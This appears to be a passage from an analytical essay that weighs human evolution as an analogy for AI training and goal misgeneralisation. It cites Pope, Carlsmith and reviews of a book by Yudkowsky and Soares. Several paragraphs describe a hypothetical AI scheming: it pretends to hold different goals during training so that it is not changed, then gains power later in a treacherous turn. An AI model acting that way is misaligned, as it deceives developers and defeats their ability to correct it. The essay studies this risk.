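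Cannell is still right that a creature can have the wrong goals without causing a disaster. Attachment to children and desire for sex have kept humanity going throughout its history, although neither is a desire for fitness. Some AI systems might also do useful work for years while pursuing goals nobody intended. But a system could also have a good record so far if its goal were safe only while it had few options. Davis's pessimist notes that industrial society has already weakened the link between loving one's children and spreading one's genes, and he thinks moving minds into computers would break it completely.

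### The separate claim of a sharp left turn

People also use human evolution to argue for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while its good behaviour fails to carry over. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and before culture almost all of that learning was lost at death. Even if culture saved only one part in 10,000, he estimates, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI training doesn't lose its learning this way, so Pope sees no similar untapped gain, although he thinks AI that helps with AI research could still bring rapid progress. One reply is that many animals already learned from their parents by imitation, so a new way to pass on knowledge may not explain the human leap. Another is that AI doing AI research could cause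 a very abrupt jump. Pope's account and both replies concern only the speed of progress, which doesn't determine whether a system learns the right goal.

### Selection and training compared

The case for treating training as safer than selection rests on several practical differences.

| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Information per step | A whole life affects gene frequencies mainly through the number of surviving offspring and relatives | Each word in a text can provide a correction, but a long task may earn only one reward |
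| Choice of reward | Nobody chooses it | Developers choose it, sometimes badly |
| Inspection | Nobody checks what a brain has come to want | Developers can test a model and partly read its internal activity |
| Correction | Requires inherited differences and many generations | Developers can penalise bad behaviour that they notice |
| Retraining | Nobody can restore an earlier population and start again | Developers can return to a saved copy and train it differently |

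Davis's optimist relies most on an argument about information. If an outer process provides feedback only on how common each gene has become, many different sets of desires could produce a good result, and which set emerges will depend on accidents of the environment. A language model has to match billions of examples, which leaves much less room for strange drives.

This argument is strongest for the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The optimist admits that training by reward would be more dangerous if a model gained most of its abilities that way rather than by copying the steps humans take to solve problems. In that respect, an agent that receives one reward at the end of a long task is closer to an evolved animal.

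More information doesn't help if all of it fits two goals equally well, as it did when the mouse's cheese was always in the corner. Developers need information from situations where the goals conflict. Natural selection also lacked such information in the case of contraception.

Developers' ability to choose the reward is a clearer advantage. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that people sometimes get pleasure from lying, stealing or hurting others, and nobody can simply switch these rewards off. Developers can decide never to reward such behaviour in a model, but they still have to recognise the behaviour, and a reward that looks harmless can encourage it.

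Researchers have had some success inspecting small systems. Davis's optimist mentions a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Researchers looked inside it and confirmed that it had learned a general method for adding numbers this way. But when the pessimist asks what program training is building inside much larger networks, the optimist can only say, uncomfortably, that people are working on it.

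Developers' greatest advantage over evolution may be that they can correct and retrain a system, but this could also fail in a way that evolution never did. Early humans did not know about natural selection, so they could not pretend to have different desires to avoid being changed by it. An AI may understand that it is in training, which makes a treacherous turn possible. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether such a system would perform well in training to gain power later.

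Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25%, stressing that this was a personal estimate. It applies to a goal-directed AI somewhat better than humans that understands its situation and has had ordinary training on varied, long, real-world tasks. He also gave reasons for hope. Before an AI understands its situation, training will penalise goals of this kind whenever they reduce its reward, and developers could strengthen that pressure by searching early for situations where it behaves badly. Developers therefore have the greatest advantage over natural selection while a system is still too limited to recognise what they are doing.

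### Three ways to use the analogy

Human evolution proves that a process can favour one thing and produce a mind that wants others, so a trained system need not want whatever its training rewarded. But few people believe it must, and Davis's optimist calls that view "a really dumb idea". The maze and CoinRun experiments also provide cleaner proof, because the researchers knew exactly what the reward was and could change one thing at a time.

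Humans are our only example of an outer process producing general intelligence. Unlike mice, humans eventually became clever enough to work out that evolution had favoured inclusive fitness. People who learn this don't adopt inclusive fitness as their goal, and go on wanting roughly what they wanted before. This is a reason not to assume that a highly intelligent AI will adopt its developers' intentions once it understands them.

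Human evolution is very weak evidence of how often training will produce the wrong goal. It is a single case, and even that depends on which species we count. Most species with brains still behave in ways that usually help them reproduce, though new environments mislead some of them. Humans are the only example if we count just the species with general intelligence, and people disagree about whether that example is a failure.

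Pope goes further and says that evolution is no evidence, because we understand why it produced human desires and the same causes are absent from AI training. This seems too strong. If humans had turned out to be devoted to maximising their own fitness, many people would reasonably have taken that as good news about AI, so the actual result must be at least slightly bad news.

How strongly human evolution counts as evidence about AI training depends on whether the two share causes. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI training is prone to producing unintended goals, and that if it is, an outcome like the human one was 90% likely. If that outcome was only 30% likely otherwise, seeing it should raise your estimate to 75%. If it was 80% likely anyway, because genes are such a clumsy way to shape a mind, your estimate should rise only to about 53%. Pope's position is effectively that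 the two likelihoods are equal. His arguments about the differences between selection and training are good reasons to think they are close.

The evidence from evolution therefore falls far short of supporting the claim in the book's title. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says that Yudkowsky and Soares have reached "new heights of unambivalence". Lawfare's review concludes that their central thesis is unproven and identifies three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Human evolution is relevant mainly to the first question and doesn't settle it.

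Mechanize criticizes the book more harshly, saying that its arguments don't rest on evidence and its theory can't be tested. As an AI company, Mechanize has an interest in the outcome, but its complaint is fair to the extent that the book relies on the analogy to predict systems that don't exist yet. The complaint is less fair to the general idea behind the analogy, which researchers have tested with trained agents.

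The analogy is most useful as a source of ideas about which mechanisms to look for. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists other similarities between evolution and machine learning. For example, people who attack AI systems with misleading inputs usually stay ahead of those who defend them, and evolution is full of similar arms races. The list also tentatively compares how language models learn from the text in their prompts with how evolution produced brains that learn. Someone compiling such a list can look for matches after seeing the results on both sides, so the list doesn't show that evolution would have predicted the AI results.

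The comparison can also mislead researchers about where to look for failures, because trained AI can fail in ways that human evolution gave no reason to expect. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that people don't usually change wildly in personality after being rewarded for one narrow kind of bad behaviour, but language models with emergent misalignment do.
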